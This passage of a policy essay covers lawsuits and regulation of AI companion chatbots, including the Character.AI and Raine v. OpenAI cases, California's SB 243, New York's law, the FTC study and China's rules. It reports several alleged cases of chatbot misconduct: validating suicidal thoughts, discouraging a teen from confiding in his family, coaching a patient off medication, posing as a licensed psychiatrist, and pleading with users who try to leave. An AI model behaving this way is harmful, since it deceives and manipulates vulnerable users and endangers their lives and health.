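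These accounts rely on leaked messages and unnamed employees. They show that managers worried about a safer model's popularity and turned to a kind of training that had gone wrong only months earlier, but they don't show that ChatGPT became less restrained as a result. Premise 4 can influence a company even if it is false, because managers who believe that restraint is driving people to rivals may abandon restraint before anyone has checked whether they are right.

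### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Lawsuits could impose the cost per harmed user that the invented market needed. The best-known case against a dedicated companion company is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent a great deal of time talking to a character on Character.AI, and she alleged that the chatbot had pushed him towards suicide.

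In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others brought by families in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026) reports that the judge then dismissed her case. According to Fortune (2026), the families' legal claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, which makes companies responsible for defective products. The filings contained no admission of liability, and the companies didn't disclose the terms.

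The settlements probably made Character.AI's way of doing business more expensive, but other companies can't tell by how much. They also left open whether a court would treat a character designed to encourage attachment as a defective product. A trial could have made public internal records showing what the company had tested and what it knew about the effects.

State governments have sued Character.AI too. Kentucky's attorney general alleged in January 2026 that its chatbots "preyed on children and led them into self-harm", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Pennsylvania sued in May because a chatbot had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number. Pennsylvania's complaint is about deception rather than engagement, so the company could address it without changing how its characters encourage users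 to keep talking.

In October, the company's chief executive blamed its bankruptcy partly on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", though it was also losing money on computing.

The bankruptcy shows why liability can be a weak deterrent. A company can't pay out more than it has, and Character.AI tried to sell its assets free of existing claims. A small company with little to lose may therefore take risks that a rich one would avoid. If so, liability would restrain large companies most and leave them exposed to competition from reckless small ones, which is the situation premise 4 describes.

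States also tried to influence what happens to users after the sale. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone buying the platform and its users' data. The company's standard contract for buyers, filed in November, included none of them. A buyer could use intimate conversations to train more engaging characters, which would affect future users too. The winning bid did, however, exclude minors' data.

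### The lawsuits against OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* will test how far the maker of a general-purpose assistant is responsible for a user who began confiding in it. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. They allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from telling his family. They also allege that OpenAI weakened safeguards and added humanlike features to increase engagement.

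OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. It also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

If both sides are right about what ChatGPT wrote, it repeatedly told Adam to seek help while discouraging him from confiding in his family. A court that only counted referrals would miss the discouragement, so it would have to look at the whole conversation to judge whether a companion showed restraint.

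Other families have brought similar claims. In October 2026, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law announced three more lawsuits. One, on behalf of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, alleges that ChatGPT "is designed to maximise engagement", according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The other two allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Florida is also suing OpenAI and Altman, according to the headline of a video accompanying CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

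Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly coached her to stop taking her medication. In a recent complaint, her parents' lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to build the protection she needed, because its published rules for its models include a limit on reproducing copyrighted text that users can't override, but give its guidance on medical advice less authority. That argument could matter for restraint. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model since discontinued.

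Families could make a similar argument about companions that plead with people who try to leave. If one company can make its characters accept a goodbye, a court might ask why another didn't. One company's restraint could then help set a standard for the rest. But the families would still have to show that the pleading caused serious harm, which is much harder than showing that it kept someone talking a little longer.

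The families' allegations remain unproven, and Raine's case and the others were still before the San Francisco court when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026. Liability gives OpenAI a reason to be careful, because it has far more to lose than Character.AI had. But liability may encourage legal caution more than restraint, since a company can add crisis messages and still flatter the much larger number of people who are lonely but not in danger.

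### What California's law requires

Unlike a lawsuit, a law can set the same rules for every company in advance. In the invented market, a law requiring both Alder and Birch to show restraint would raise each company's profits from $25 million to $30 million. A restrained company would therefore have a commercial reason to support the law.

California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that people use only for tasks such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant such as ChatGPT could therefore count as a companion, because people also use it for company. According to California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, companies must:

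- tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring people who express such thoughts to a crisis service;
- warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors;
- tell users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break;
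- take reasonable measures to keep sexual images and direct sexual suggestions from those minors.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. A high number could mean that a company is good at recognising distress, that it has many distressed users or that it sends crisis messages to users who don't need them. The reports won't include how often users became dependent on a companion or how often it tried to stop them from leaving.

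Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. In the invented market, $1,000 per harmed user would lower an unrestrained company's profit by only $1 per subscriber. A company that was the only one to abandon restraint would still earn $34.3 million, compared with $30 million if it kept it. Actual losses after a death or a serious illness could be much larger. But the law doesn't prohibit companions from being flattering or clingy, so nobody can sue under it for that alone.

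### The limits on engagement that California dropped

An earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, went much further. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025). It also covered rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions. Slot machines pay out this way, and a character that becomes affectionate after an unpredictable number of messages could have a similar appeal.

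Legislators removed both limits before passing the bill. They also replaced independent audits with companies' own reports, and restricted the three-hour reminders to users whom companies know to be minors. In its final analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee acknowledges that the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill. Some supporters withdrew. The July analysis lists the American Academy of Pediatrics in California and Common Sense Media as supporters, but the September one does not.

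The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, objected that a general ban on encouraging engagement would restrict speech. Under the US Constitution, the state would need a compelling reason for such a restriction and would have to tailor it narrowly. The foundation doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify limiting what every adult could experience.

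This objection has some force. "Shall we talk about your interview tomorrow?" encourages someone to come back, but it may also be kind and useful. Trials of companion use haven't found average harm large enough to justify banning all such messages. The objection is weaker against a narrower rule, such as a ban on characters claiming to suffer when someone leaves. That rule would still allow friendly questions, and people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments stayed longer after manipulative goodbyes without enjoying the extra conversation.

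Washington State's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 legislative session, takes this narrower approach for minors. Its list of manipulative engagement techniques includes simulating loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end a conversation. California's reminders do not address such tactics for keeping users.

### New York, the Federal Trade Commission and China

New York's law has been in force since 5 November 2025. Rijo explains that it applies to systems that remember users between sessions, ask unprompted questions about their emotions and sustain a conversation about personal matters. These systems must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind all users, not only minors, at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

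At the maximum rate, a year-long violation would cost a company about $5.5 million, more than Character.AI earned in its best month. That gives even a large companion company a strong reason to install the reminders, but no reason to stop flattering people. Under this definition, a company could also try to avoid the law by stopping its companion from asking unprompted questions about feelings. This would remove one way of keeping people talking, but it would also prevent the companion from asking a withdrawn user whether she had seen her friends.

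In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The orders are part of a study, so they don't impose penalties, but the commission can use what it learns in later cases. The most useful evidence would be A/B test results, especially for any version that increased use but that the company rejected for users' sake.

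China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required a pop-up reminder after two hours of continuous use and told companies to intervene when people showed signs of dependence. It also said companies shouldn't design products to replace human contact. These provisions addressed emotional reliance much more directly than the Californian law does.

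The *South China Morning Post* reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as the rules approached. The decision shows that regulation can lead large companies to withdraw a feature, not just add a pop-up. Both companies have much bigger businesses, so they could probably give up these characters without losing much revenue. A company that sells nothing else would have a stronger reason to keep its characters and try to make them comply. Removing characters instead of restraining them may also cause people who were attached to them the same kind of loss that Replika's users suffered in 2023.

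### Reminders, small companies and unregulated services

Break reminders are easy to ignore, and no published trial appears to have tested whether they help. A three-hour interval also misses most use. Someone who chats for two hours every night would spend about 60 hours a month with her companion without ever seeing California's break reminder. Reminders cost little and leave people free to continue, but legislators may treat the problem as solved once companies have installed them.

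Compliance could also favour large companies, because much of its cost doesn't depend on how many users a company has. If age checks, a crisis protocol and legal advice cost $50,000 a year, an app with 10 million users would pay less than a cent per user, while one with 10,000 would pay $5. The smaller companion apps earned an average of about $30,000 each in half a year, so such a cost could drive many of them out of business.

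Losing small companies would matter more if they offered better companions or kept prices down than if they survived only by skipping basic protections. Legislators could reduce the burden on them by making simple age checks and crisis protocols available to all companies, and by applying audits and reporting duties only to companies above a certain size. But exempting small companies from the limits on manipulation would be a mistake, because users might then move to them from large companies that follow the limits.

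The possibility that people will move to unregulated services is the most serious objection, since it is premise 4 applied to a whole state or country. People can use foreign apps or run an open model on their own computers. Someone who loses an affectionate character because of a new rule may look for another on a service with fewer safeguards, and if she gets into trouble there, it may go unnoticed.

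A rule can reduce harm overall even if it drives some users to unregulated services. Suppose it halves the rate of serious harm among users who stay, while those who leave face twice the original rate. Total harm falls as long as fewer than a third of users leave. If those who leave faced four times the original rate, the limit would be one in seven. Rules that preserve warmth and target pleading or deception are safer than bans on companionship because fewer people are likely to leave.

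App stores could make unregulated services harder to find, since most people don't run their own models. But the stores would have to check what developers tell them. Rijo reports that Deepsee.io found 4,346 companion apps, 60 percent of which had store ratings that let minors access them. Of the 306 apps in both major stores, 106 were accessible to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ in Apple's store. A company that excluded minors could therefore lose them to an app in the same store that declared itself suitable for children.
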